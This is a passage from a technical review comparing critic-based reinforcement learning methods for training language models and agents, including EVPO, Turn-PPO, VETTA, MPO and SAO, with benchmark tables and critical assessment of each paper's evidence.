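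EVPO calculates explained variance for each group of attempts at the same task. If it is above zero, EVPO uses the critic's predictions as the baseline. Otherwise, it uses the group's average. Because the calculation is separate for each task, predicting only which tasks are hard does not raise a critic's explained variance. Pan and colleagues prove that the rule never gives noisier advantages than the better of the two baselines. They acknowledge that the proof assumes explained variance is known exactly, whereas EVPO has to estimate it from a small group.

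Pan and colleagues also directly tested whether an inaccurate critic harms the policy. They added random noise to a trained critic's predictions in FrozenLake, a simple grid game. The policy did worse as the noise increased and failed completely at the highest noise level.

EVPO had the highest score on all four tasks in the main comparison:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | DAPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
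| Competition maths | 37.3 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 41.6 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 31.4 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 60.4 |
| FrozenLake | 61.1 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 68.4 |
| WebShop | 25.2 | 14.3 | 12.7 | 30.3 |

Each figure is a method's best score at any point in training, on only 32 problems with 16 attempts each. EVPO's lead over DAPO in maths is equivalent to solving one more of the 32 problems.

### Modelling how the value changes

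In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) address the problem that critics often miss how values change within an answer. TPPO stands for Tracking-Value PPO and does not involve truncation. They measured true values at nine points in each answer, using 128 continuations per point, and checked whether PPO's critic correctly predicted a rise or a fall between neighbouring points. The critic did no better than chance, with an accuracy of 50.3% at the start of training and 45.9% at the end.

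Their repair uses Bayes' rule. If the final reward is 0 or 1, then V is a probability, and each token a changes its log-odds by

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

The same holds for larger actions if their effects are predictable. In the coding example, writing the test raises the value from 0.50 to 0.60, so the odds of success rise from 1 to 1.5. The agent therefore writes the test 1.5 times as often in attempts that succeed as in attempts that fail.

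An ordinary critic predicts the value at each token separately. The new critic instead outputs a change in log-odds at each token, adds up all the changes so far, and converts the sum into a probability. It learns from the same final scores as an ordinary critic and needs no extra attempts.

The policy improved considerably. Averaged over seven sets of maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.9%, compared with 37.5% for PPO and 38.5% for GRPO. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.6%, compared with 34.6% for PPO and 35.4% for GRPO. The critic's predictions of rises and falls improved much less. Their accuracy rose from 50.7% to 52.7% when Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed policy.

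Better tracking of single steps therefore probably isn't the whole explanation. The main experiments used λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and the new critic's predictions were closer to the true values throughout the answer. Another likely factor is that its predictions always lie between 0 and 1, so a correct answer can't get a negative advantage, as it could if an ordinary critic predicted 1.2. Giving an ordinary critic the same limits and loss function improved PPO, but less than the full method did.

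### Predicting a distribution instead of a number

*Start Classifying* changes only the critic's output and training loss. Its method, HL-Gauss PPO, divides the range of possible values into 101 bins, and the critic predicts a probability for each bin. The training target is a small bell curve around the observed return rather than a single bin, which discourages overconfident predictions. PPO then uses the average of the predicted distribution as the value, so the policy update stays the same.

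The ordinary critic was overconfident when failure was likely, which made the sizes of positive and negative advantages very uneven. HL-Gauss PPO aims to correct this error. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 18.7% on five sets of hard maths problems, compared with 15.9% for PPO and 16.0% for DAPO. It solved 48.1% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 38.5% for PPO. The model had solved 40.7% before any reinforcement learning, so PPO made it slightly worse on this measure.

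Some of HL-Gauss PPO's lead over PPO may be due to chance. With final scores of 0 or 1 and λ = 1, it should hardly matter whether the target is a single bin or is split between two neighbouring ones. Yet in one control experiment, these two versions scored 14.9% and 17.6%, a difference almost as large as HL-Gauss PPO's lead.

### How much better than GRPO?

| Method | Policy's parameters | Critic-free method | With repaired critic | Lead in points |
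|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-PPO | 32 billion | 38.9 (GRPO) | 48.8 | 9.9 |
| VAPO | 32 billion | 50 (DAPO) | 60 | 10 |
| Truncated PPO | 32 billion | 50 (DAPO) | 62 | 12 |
| AsyPPO | 14 billion | GRPO | | about 3 |
| EVPO | 7 billion | 38.5 (DAPO) | 41.6 | 3.1 |
| Tracking-Value PPO | 8 billion | 38.5 (GRPO) | 45.9 | 7.4 |
| HL-Gauss PPO | 7 billion | 16.0 (DAPO) | 18.7 | 2.7 |

The three largest leads come from ByteDance and were measured on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Other researchers who tried ByteDance's methods on smaller models didn't get similar leads. Shan and colleagues found VC-PPO only 0.2 points ahead of GRPO. Wang and colleagues found VAPO behind GRPO by 3.4 and 0.9 points on the two model sizes they tested. These results make it doubtful that the leads would carry over to other setups, but they don't refute the original results, because VAPO's settings may suit larger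 models and longer answers.

Ordinary PPO gives more consistent results, coming within about one point of GRPO or DAPO in the maths experiments of Pan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and *Start Classifying*. The collapse to 5% in ByteDance's experiments therefore seems to result from a bad starting point and an unsuitable λ, and developers can avoid it. The evidence that a repaired critic beats a well-tuned critic-free method is weaker, because every lead in the table comes from a paper introducing or promoting the winning method.

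The comparisons generally use the same training problems for each method, but they don't match computation. The critic-based methods train and run a second model, while GRPO isn't given the same extra computation to generate more answers in the main comparisons. VAPO's three runs are the only repeated training runs among the main results, and Liu and colleagues say their conclusions need testing with more random seeds. These experiments therefore give some support to the claim that critics improve credit assignment where a verifier exists, but they aren't the controlled test needed to evaluate it.

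### What maths can show about agents

Some of the faults should matter less for agents. If an algorithm treats each turn as one step, the final reward of a 64-turn attempt still has a weight of 0.95<sup>64</sup>, or about 4%, at the first turn. But an agent's critic also has to predict how the environment will respond, and none of the maths experiments tests that.

EVPO's other three tasks involve acting over several turns. PPO scored far higher than GRPO on them, although the two were almost level in maths. This may mean that critics are more useful to agents, but the GRPO runs, which had no critic, look weak. GRPO reached only 14.3% on WebShop with a 3-billion-parameter model, whereas Feng and colleagues got 56.8% using GRPO with a model half that size. The setups differ, but such a large gap suggests that better settings could have raised GRPO's scores a great deal.

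Maths is also ideal for critic-free methods, because the policy can attempt every problem as often as developers like. Wang and colleagues partly removed this advantage by allowing only one answer per problem in each round, which rules out GRPO. PPO's average with the 8-billion-parameter model hardly changed (37.4%, compared with 37.5% with eight answers), and Tracking-Value PPO still reached 44.9%. At least in maths, then, a critic can work without groups of answers with little loss in performance. This is encouraging for agents that get only one attempt at a task, although here a verifier still scored every answer and the problems never changed in response to the policy's actions.

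## Training experiments on agents that act over many turns

In the maths experiments, the policy writes without interruption until it has an answer, but an agent has to stop after each output and wait for a reply it doesn't control. This makes a critic's predictions harder to learn and raises the question of whether credit should go to single tokens or whole turns.

### When the environment answers back

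Suppose the coding agent runs the existing tests, and the transcript so far doesn't reveal whether they will pass. The value is 0.50 before the command. It rises to 0.80 if the tests pass and drops to 0.20 if they fail, and both are equally likely. The command has an advantage of 0, because the average value afterwards is still 0.50, but its TD error is either +0.30 or −0.30. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, write this as

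$$\delta_t = A(s_t,a_t) + \zeta_t$$

where ζ is the luck of the reply, which averages zero when the critic is correct. They add that using a tool doesn't by itself make the outcome random, since some tools always give the same reply to the same call.

The reply to a tool call may be thousands of tokens long. The agent didn't choose those tokens, so the policy shouldn't get credit for them. Hou and colleagues' method, single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), leaves them out of the GAE calculation, which jumps from the last token of one of the agent's outputs to the first token of the next. Any change in value that the reply causes therefore appears in the TD error of the tool call's last token, which may be a closing bracket.

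This would do no harm with a perfect critic, because its prediction would already have changed at the token that determined the command. If the critic's prediction changes only when the error message arrives, training penalizes the bracket for the bad command. At λ = 0.95 per token, a choice made 100 tokens earlier would get about 0.6% of that penalty.

The alternative is to treat the whole output as one action. Its TD error is the value at the start of the next turn minus the value at the start of this one, and the critic's predictions in between cancel out. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which errors in those predictions reverse a per-token update. The first token of a four-token output decides between answers worth 0.55 and 0.45. The critic correctly predicts 0.50 at the start, but after the first token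 it predicts 0.35 for the better answer and 0.65 for the worse one. At λ = 0.8 per token, the better choice gets a credit of about −0.05, whereas treating the turn as one action gives the correct credit of 0.55 − 0.50 = +0.05. The drawback is that every token in the turn gets the same credit, including any irrelevant reasoning before the tool call.

### From ArCHer to Turn-PPO

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two-level design for language-model agents. At the upper level, a critic learns the values of complete outputs by bootstrapping from one turn to the next. At the lower level, a policy-gradient method adjusts the token probabilities, treating each output as a separate task whose only reward is the critic's value estimate for the finished output.

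*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies PPO to whole turns. The critic makes one prediction per turn, after reading the environment's latest reply, and GAE is computed over turns instead of tokens. PPO's probability ratio also covers the turn's complete output, so it is the product of the ratios of all the output's tokens. If an update makes each of 200 tokens 0.1% more likely, the output becomes 22% more likely, which is outside the usual clipping range. Turn-PPO therefore clips much more often than ordinary PPO.

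They compared the methods on WebShop, the simulated online shop, and Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The figures are average rewards:

| Task and model | GRPO | PPO per token | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B with long reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
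| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

The lead over ordinary PPO is small on WebShop and larger on Sokoban. Li and colleagues attribute it to a more accurate critic. They think a per-token critic has trouble because the text usually grows by one token at a time but sometimes by a whole reply, and the critic learns an average of the two patterns. This explanation is doubtful for their own experiments, because they had to set γ and λ to 1 for ordinary PPO to keep training from diverging. If the critic's λ is 1, it learns directly from final returns, and the size of the step to the next state doesn't affect its targets.

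Besides its value estimates, Turn-PPO differed from ordinary PPO in two ways that could each account for some of its lead. It clipped whole turns, and it worked best with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, which are usable settings when an attempt has ten turns rather than thousands of tokens.

Li and colleagues tried several remedies for GRPO's collapses on WebShop. Removing the division by the standard deviation didn't help, nor did removing the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference model. Using more tasks with fewer attempts at each only delayed the collapse. PPO, by contrast, did best with a single attempt per task, which Li and colleagues attribute to training the critic on a greater variety of tasks.

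### Combining turn and token credit

Two papers from October 2026 arrived at nearly the same formula for giving credit at both levels. For token j in turn k, the advantage is

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{token}}_{k,j} - \bar{A}^{\text{token}}_k\right)$$

where the bar marks the average over all tokens in that turn, and α sets the strength of the token part. The subtraction makes the token part sum to zero within each turn. The turn's advantage thus fixes the average credit, and the token part only shifts credit between tokens.

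In the failed coding attempt, the values before the four turns were 0.50, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. With a turn-level λ of 0.8, writing the test gets a turn advantage of −0.34, because much of the penalty for later overwriting the file carries back to it. Suppose the output of that turn has three tokens, and the critic predicts 0.50, 0.50 and 0.58 before them and 0.60 after the environment's reply. The second token raises the value most. With a token-level λ of 0.95 and α = 1, the three tokens get adjustments of +0.023, +0.028 and −0.051. All three tokens become less likely, and the third is reduced the most.

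#### VETTA

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train a critic with two value heads, one for turns and one for tokens. They set λ to 0.95 for turns and 1 for tokens. At λ = 1, each token's advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction before that token. Subtracting the turn's average removes the return, so the token part becomes

$$\alpha\left(\bar{V}_k - V_{k,j}\right)$$

VETTA relies entirely on the critic to distinguish between tokens within a turn. A token gets extra credit if the critic's prediction before it was lower than the average for that output. The final outcome still influences this credit, because the token head learns from final returns.

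On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks, and Sokoban, VETTA had the highest success rate. GiGPO, the method that compares actions taken from repeated states, and GRPO don't use a critic:

| Method | ScienceWorld, 7B model | Sokoban, reward only at the end, 3B model | Sokoban, frequent rewards, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.1 | 28.7 | 60.9 |
| GiGPO | 40.2 | 63.8 | 47.7 |
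| PPO per token | 40.6 | 35.4 | 29.2 |
| Turn-PPO | 50.7 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| VETTA | 52.2 | 84.9 | 80.7 |

Turn-level credit accounts for most of the gain over ordinary PPO here, and token-level credit adds only a few points. The same holds on ALFWorld, a simulated household, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 95.5% with VETTA and 94.3% with Turn-PPO. On WebShop, VETTA scored 76.0%, GiGPO 75.2% and token-level PPO 74.8%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VETTA led the best alternative by about 6 points on both tasks. GRPO trained on Sokoban without collapsing, and with frequent rewards it scored twice as high as token-level PPO. The collapses in the Turn-PPO experiments were therefore probably specific to their setup.

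Chen and colleagues also varied the kind of credit on WebShop, using the smaller model:

| Credit for the policy | What the critic learned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token only | Both values | 67.4 |
| Turn only | Both values | 59.8 |
| Turn plus token, without subtracting the average | Both values | 55.0 |
| Turn plus token, with the average subtracted | Both values | 72.8 |
| Token only | Token values | 44.8 |
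| Turn only | Turn values | 68.0 |

Subtracting the average made a difference of 17.8 points. Token credit beat turn credit by 7.6 points when the critic learned both kinds of value, but turn credit won by 23.2 points when the critic learned only the kind it needed. Such large swings suggest that these results depend heavily on how well each critic happened to train. The paper's error margins can't confirm this, because they come from evaluating one trained model with three random seeds, not from repeating the training.

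VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the language model's 28 layers. On ALFWorld and WebShop, it led to higher success rates than a critic with all 28. The median time to run and train the critic also fell, from 152 to 19.7 seconds per step on ALFWorld and from 92.2 to 7.9 seconds on WebShop. This weakens DeepSeek's objection that critics require too much computation, at least for such tasks. The results also suggest that judging progress in a simulated household or shop takes little understanding. A two-layer critic can learn that holding the right object is a good sign, but it is unlikely to recognise a subtle flaw in a proof or a program.

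#### Multiscale Policy Optimization

Ren and colleagues' method, MPO, uses one critic for both turns and tokens, with λ = 0.8 per turn and 0.95 per token. It stops the token-level sum at the end of each turn. Like Turn-PPO, it calculates the probability ratio for the whole output, but it uses each token's own advantage in the gradient. If all tokens shared the gradient of that ratio, the token adjustments would cancel out because they sum to zero.

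They trained two Qwen3 models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for any token. The tasks include three sets of questions that the agent answers by searching (BrowseComp-Plus, GAIA and HLE) and Automation Bench, where a program checks the state in which the agent leaves its environment. With the smaller model, single attempts succeeded at these rates:

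| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE | Automation Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3 | 33.9 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| PPO per token | 40.9 | 31.7 | 7.2 | 11.7 |
| VAPO | 43.2 | 33.9 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| SAO | 43.8 | 35.6 | 8.2 | 12.1 |
| MPO, turn credit only | 41.8 | 34.2 | 7.9 | not tested |
| MPO, ratio per token | 45.7 | 36.4 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| MPO | 48.1 | 39.5 | 9.9 | 13.3 |

MPO also scored highest on every measure with the larger model, though its lead on HLE was only 0.12 points. The version with a separate ratio for each token still beat ordinary PPO on all the search tasks, so the gain doesn't come only from the change in clipping. Switching to ratios for whole turns raised the smaller model's success rates by 0.9 to 3.1 points on the four tasks in the table.

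The results on Automation Bench are the most favourable to critics in general. With the small model, all the methods with a critic scored at least 11.5%, while GRPO and a related critic-free method, GSPO, scored 4.3% and 5.2%. With the larger model, ordinary PPO scored 14.2% and GRPO scored 5.0%. These tasks allowed up to 50 steps, compared with 20 turns for search, so credit assignment may matter most here. However, the training data are a company's private collection, and Ren and colleagues ran each method once and picked the best checkpoint from each run.

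MPO uses λ = 0.8, which gives the final reward a weight of only 21% for the first turn of an eight-turn attempt. The remaining weight goes to the critic's predictions at later turns, so MPO relies heavily on bootstrapping. A λ of 0.8 did better than 0.6 and 0.85, but the test didn't include λ = 1, so it doesn't show whether using the critic's predictions was better than waiting for the result.

#### How much of the value changes between turns?

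To justify giving the turn a central role, Ren and colleagues examined the critic's predictions in 2,048 attempts from eight checkpoints of a single run that trained the smaller model to search. In the median attempt, differences between the turns' average predictions accounted for 89.5% of the variance in predictions. Differences between turns were larger than those within turns in 93.8% of attempts.

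The reported figure doesn't show that the value mostly changes when the environment replies. The attempts had about eight turns on average. If a quantity drifts at random, independently of the turns, and its path is cut into n equal pieces, the variance within the pieces is on average 1/n of the total. With eight pieces, 87.5% of the variance is between them, almost the same as the reported figure. Any quantity that changes gradually would give a similar result.

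In a more informative measurement from the paper's appendix, changes at the boundaries between turns account for only 9.2% of the squared changes between the critic's neighbouring predictions. Much of the remainder may be small fluctuations that cancel out, but the predictions clearly change within turns as well. Because they are predictions rather than true values, they can't show where an attempt actually succeeded or failed. The measurement is consistent with a method that uses both turns and tokens, but it gives little reason to prefer turns over tokens.

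### Why SAO's ablation favours tokens

Hou and colleagues' experiments with SAO seem to contradict Turn-PPO. They replaced the critic's per-token values with per-turn values in two ways and compared the results after 400 training steps. On AIME 2025, the per-turn versions scored 85.8% and 87.3%, compared with 89.8% for the per-token version. On BeyondAIME, a harder set of maths problems, the per-turn versions scored 60.5% and 62.8%, compared with 66.8% for the per-token version.

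One possible explanation is the kind of task. A maths problem may need thousands of tokens of reasoning in one turn, and the decisive idea or mistake can occur anywhere among them, so one value per turn can't locate it. In Sokoban or a simulated household, an output mainly serves to choose one simple action, so little is lost by giving all its tokens the same credit.

The choice of λ may matter as much. Per-turn values help by removing the critic's errors within a turn, but those errors affect the policy's average update only through bootstrapping, with a weight proportional to 1 − λ. SAO sets λ so close to 1 that most of the credit comes from the final result. Removing these errors therefore helps SAO little, while per-turn values still remove the separate baseline for each token.

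The MPO results support this reading. Turn credit alone beat ordinary PPO on all three search tasks but scored lower on each than SAO, which gives credit per token. The differences from SAO are at most 2 points, and the two methods also update the policy differently. Still, the ranking matches the one Hou and colleagues found, even though the MPO paper argues for turn-level credit.

These papers disagree less than they seem to, because SAO's ablation shows that replacing token values with turn values can do harm, while VETTA and MPO add turn credit and keep the token values. No one has yet compared token values alone, turn values alone and the two combined, using the same λ span, clipping and critic, on tasks with both long and short turns. The evidence so far favours combining the two levels, but it doesn't establish that turns are the better unit.

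### Starting with an untrained critic

SAO relies on a critic that its developers trained extensively beforehand and haven't released. Bai and colleagues built a version without this preparation, which they call LiSAO, and compared it with GRPO. Both methods trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on the same maths problems. In one setting, the model wrote a single answer. In the other, called ReTool, it could run Python code over up to 16 turns. The figures are average accuracies on three years of AIME:

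| Method | Single answer, step 100 | Single answer, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

GRPO did better on single answers, but the critic-based method eventually did better when the model used tools. Bai and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because one final score gives little information about the separate parts of an attempt, while a critic can distinguish a plan, a tool call and a later mistake. But the final differences of 1.7 and 1.4 points each amount to between one and two of the 90 test problems. The two settings also started from different versions of the model, so the reversal may not be due to the tools. LiSAO also uses SAO's high λ, so its critic mostly supplies a baseline for each state and does little to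 isolate a good turn in a failed attempt.

The early deficit is much larger. When the policy began training at step 10, the critic's explained variance was about −3 for single answers and −5 for tool use, so the critic was adding a great deal of noise. Explained variance rose above zero after about 30 steps for single answers and 36 for tool use. With tools, it reached about 0.4 by step 200, while LiSAO caught up with GRPO. But for single answers, LiSAO fell behind only after step 50, when explained variance was already positive, so an untrained critic can't fully explain that gap.

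Their repair, Li²SAO, starts with GRPO and trains a critic on the side:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at each problem and learns from GRPO's advantages, so the critic can't mislead it.
2. The critic learns to predict each attempt's score minus the group's average. Knowing that a problem is hard no longer helps it. It has to learn which attempts at the same problem succeed.
3. The critic skips the opening tokens that an attempt shares with attempts that ended differently, and an extra loss term penalises it for ranking a failed attempt above a successful one.
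4. Once the critic predicts these differences well enough for ten steps in a row, or after 150 steps at the latest, training switches permanently to one attempt per problem. The policy then learns from the critic through GAE, and the critic returns to predicting ordinary scores.

The second step addresses the weakness that direct tests found in maths critics, whose estimates reflected the problem but not the individual step in the solution. Removing the centred target, along with the two parts that depend on it, lowered the final AIME 2025 score by 3.3 points for single answers and 4.1 points with Python. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each drop amounts to about one problem.

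The critic cannot explain all of Li²SAO's success. It did not influence the policy until the switch at step 142 for single answers and step 137 for tool use, but Li²SAO was already 7.4 points ahead of GRPO on single answers at step 100. Until the switch, the two methods differed in how they limit policy updates, so either this difference or chance must explain the early lead. The final lead of 3.4 points may have the same cause.

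The comparison is more useful for training time. On the same eight GPUs, 500 steps with tools took 33.1 hours with Li²SAO, 35.5 with LiSAO, and 39.6 with GRPO using the faster of two ways to divide the GPUs. GRPO doesn't train a critic, but it has to wait for the slowest of eight attempts, which added more time than training a critic did. Bai and colleagues report that Li²SAO is also effective for larger models on software-engineering tasks of up to 300 turns.

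*SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) saves memory in another way, by putting the policy and the value predictions into one model, so that no second large model is needed. It too learns from single attempts. Bai and colleagues describe the two functions as sharing a backbone, meaning the layers that process the text. The critic can therefore use whatever the policy has learned about the task. However, in any shared model the value loss also changes the layers that the policy depends on, so a badly fitting critic can disturb the policy directly, even where its predictions serve only as a baseline. VETTA avoids this risk by using a small, separate critic.

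### Judging in words or in hindsight

The critics described so far output a number. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), the critic is a language model that evaluates an action in words. An ordinary critic might lower its prediction from 0.60 to 0.20 after the agent overwrites the configuration file, and this drop indicates that something went wrong. A written critique can add that the file contained settings the program needs and that the agent should have made a copy. The policy can use the critique to propose a better action and then learn from that proposal, without finding one by trial and error.

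A critique that proposes a correction could help most where there are many possible actions and few good ones, but it also requires more of the critic. A numerical estimate can be checked against the average result of repeated continuations, as in the tests on maths problems, while a critique may name the wrong cause and still sound convincing. If the policy learns from the proposed correction, an error in the explanation affects what the agent does next as well as the strength of the update.

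*HCAPO* (2026) uses a language model as a critic after the attempt has ended. The principle of judging in hindsight follows from Bayes' rule, which Tracking-Value PPO also uses. For final scores of 0 or 1, the rule gives

$$\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)} = \frac{P(a\mid s,\ \text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

An action is good if it is more common among successful attempts than among all attempts from the same state. Estimating this from data would take many attempts from that state. A language model given the outcome of an attempt can instead assess how well each action fits that outcome.

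With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO improved on GRPO's success rate by 7.7% on WebShop and 13.8% on ALFWorld. If these are percentage points above the GRPO scores that Feng and colleagues published for a model of that size, HCAPO reached about 74% on WebShop and 91% on ALFWorld. GiGPO reached 75% and 90% without using a language model as a judge, so simpler comparisons between attempts may provide much of the gain.

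Hindsight gives the judge more information, but it can also mislead. The judge may treat even a detour as a sensible part of the plan when its input shows that the attempt succeeded. Du and colleagues found that prompted language models were poor at identifying which steps in maths solutions had changed the chance of success. The method also works only after the attempt is over, so it can improve credit assignment but can't provide the early learning signal that Sutskever described.

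### What small models in simulated shops can show

These experiments use multi-turn tasks, so they are more relevant to agents than the maths results are. Most of them still differ from the work of a coding agent in ways that favour simple critics. WebShop gives the agent about ten actions, and the search experiments allow 20 turns and about 33,000 tokens, while coding agents make hundreds of tool calls. The simulated environments are also more predictable. A shop's prices don't change during an attempt, and a household task has a limited set of rooms, objects and actions, so a critic can see many near-copies of each situation during training.

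Scores on the older tasks are also close to the maximum. VETTA and Turn-PPO both solve about 95% of ALFWorld with a model from 2024, which leaves little room to distinguish methods. Implementation details often change scores by more than the remaining differences between methods. GRPO collapsed on Sokoban in one set of experiments and worked in another, and its WebShop scores differ widely between papers.

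The policies have between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters, except in the coding experiment, which used larger models. A stronger policy recovers from more of its mistakes, so each action affects its chance of success less, which gives a critic less to detect. But a critic built from a stronger model may also understand the task better. Results from small models can't show which effect is larger.

Within these limits, critics look more useful for agents than for single answers. PPO with a critic did much better than GRPO on Automation Bench at both model sizes, and turn-level critics beat GRPO by wide margins on ScienceWorld and Sokoban. GiGPO is still a strong alternative where states recur. All the methods had a verifier for every attempt, and almost all of them trained on tasks that the agent could repeat from the same starting point.

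## Reports from large training runs that returned to critics

Most of the experiments so far trained models with at most 32 billion parameters. In 2026, three Chinese developers reported using critics to train coding agents, two of which were much larger. Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) used one for GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model released in June. Kuaishou, a video company, used one for its coding model KAT-Coder-V2.5, and Tencent used one for T1, a 122-billion-parameter agent that works in a Linux terminal. Their reasons for preferring a critic to GRPO mostly concern the practical difficulties of long attempts, not the accuracy of the critic's predictions.

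### Why long attempts fit badly into groups

Z.ai designed GLM-5.2 for coding jobs that take hours and thousands of steps, according to The Decoder. An agent that works this long can run out of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, then typically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. This process, called *compaction*, splits one attempt into several pieces, each with a different opening text.

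Z.ai trained its earlier models with GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on GLM-5.2, the company switched to PPO because it couldn't easily average attempts that it had divided into pieces. Kuaishou's KwaiKAT team gives the same reason in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) and adds that sub-agents and rewritten queries also split attempts.

Suppose four attempts at a task score 0, 1, 1 and 0 and consist of 5, 1, 2 and 4 pieces. The average score per attempt is 0.5, but only 3 of the 12 pieces come from successful attempts, so the average per piece is 0.25. If the per-piece average is the baseline, a success gets +0.75 instead of +0.50 only because the failed attempts were longer. Developers can avoid this by averaging over attempts and adjusting the weight of each piece, so GRPO can still be used with compaction. But the fourth piece of an attempt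 starts from a summary that no other attempt shares, and the group's average doesn't measure how promising that summary is. A critic can read the summary and predict the attempt's score from that point.

Slow attempts are another problem. For each batch of 512, Yang and colleagues at Tencent start 560 attempts, keep the first 512 to finish and cancel the rest. In one step they cancelled 48 of 561. If those cancellations were spread at random over groups of eight, about half the groups would lose at least one member. Training on single attempts avoids incomplete groups, but the rule still removes the slowest attempts, which are often on the hardest tasks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this bias but haven't fixed it.

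Waiting also makes the data outdated. In *asynchronous* training, the policy keeps learning while attempts are still running. If a finished attempt has to wait for the slowest one in its group, the policy may have changed considerably by the time it learns from that attempt. Hou and colleagues give this as their main reason for dropping groups in SAO, the method behind GLM-5.2.

Finally, GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails, and Yang and colleagues say such groups are common on hard terminal tasks. Grouping also reduces the variety of tasks in a batch. A batch of 512 attempts can cover 512 tasks if each is attempted once, but only 64 if each is attempted eight times.

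### How SAO learns from single attempts

SAO makes one attempt at each task and trains on it as soon as it finishes. The policy can change while the agent is working, so a single attempt may span several versions of it. Computing PPO's probability ratio requires the probability each token had when the agent wrote it. Storing every old version of a large model to recompute these probabilities would be impractical, so SAO records them during the attempt.

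SAO also changes PPO's clipping. PPO ignores a token only if its probability has already moved far enough in the direction favoured by its advantage. SAO ignores every token whose ratio of current to original probability is outside a set range, whatever its advantage. The range was 0.7 to 6 in the maths experiments and 0.2 to 4 in the coding experiments. Suppose a token with a positive advantage has dropped from 30% to 15% probability since the agent wrote it, a ratio of 0.5. PPO would raise the probability again, while SAO with the maths settings would leave the token out. SAO gives up some useful corrections to keep very outdated tokens from destabilising training.

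Without a group, the critic has to provide the baseline, and Hou and colleagues make four changes to how they train and use it:

- The critic learns from a large set of attempts before the policy starts to change.
- It makes two updates for every update of the policy, so that it can keep up.
- Its attention layers stay frozen. These layers combine information from different parts of the text, and the critic's unusually large gradients came mainly from them. Only the layers that process each token separately continue to learn. Hou and colleagues suspect that the pretrained attention layers can already find the relevant tokens.
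- The advantage calculation skips the text that comes from the environment, as the previous section described.

### What the 30-billion-parameter experiments found

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. They first taught it to combine reasoning with Python, and then trained it on maths problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
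|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO with the new clipping only | 94.2 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 71.3 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

The clipping made the largest difference, raising GRPO's scores by 12 points on average, mainly because ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps while the version with the new clipping kept learning. SAO added another 4 points. The fourth row appears to show results for single attempts with a critic trained in the ordinary way. If so, replacing groups of attempts with single attempts and such a critic gained little more than 1 of those 4 points on average, and the changes to the critic's training gained most of the rest.

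SAO and GRPO with the new clipping performed about equally until step 400, after which SAO moved ahead. Around the same step, SAO's critic began to explain much more of the variance in returns than a critic updated only once per policy update. This timing fits the view that a better critic helped.

Before reinforcement learning, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 23.0% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 27.0% after GRPO with the new clipping and 29.8% after SAO. The agent could take up to 300 turns, so this test is much closer to a real coding agent's work than a simulated shop is. But SAO's lead over GRPO is 14 problems, and Hou and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

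The GRPO runs used 16 problems per batch with eight attempts each, while SAO used 128 problems with one attempt each. SAO therefore trained on a greater variety of problems, which may explain part of its lead. A critic makes this possible, but so would any other baseline that works with a single attempt per problem.

Further runs removed or replaced parts of SAO:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
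|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Running mean instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Freezing the attention layers made a difference of 6.7 points on one test and 0.3 on the other, so its benefit is uncertain. Without the new clipping, VAPO, which also has a critic, collapsed after about 90 steps. Hou and colleagues call value pretraining essential, but the tables don't include a run without it. When Bai and colleagues ran SAO without value pretraining, the critic did add noise at the start.

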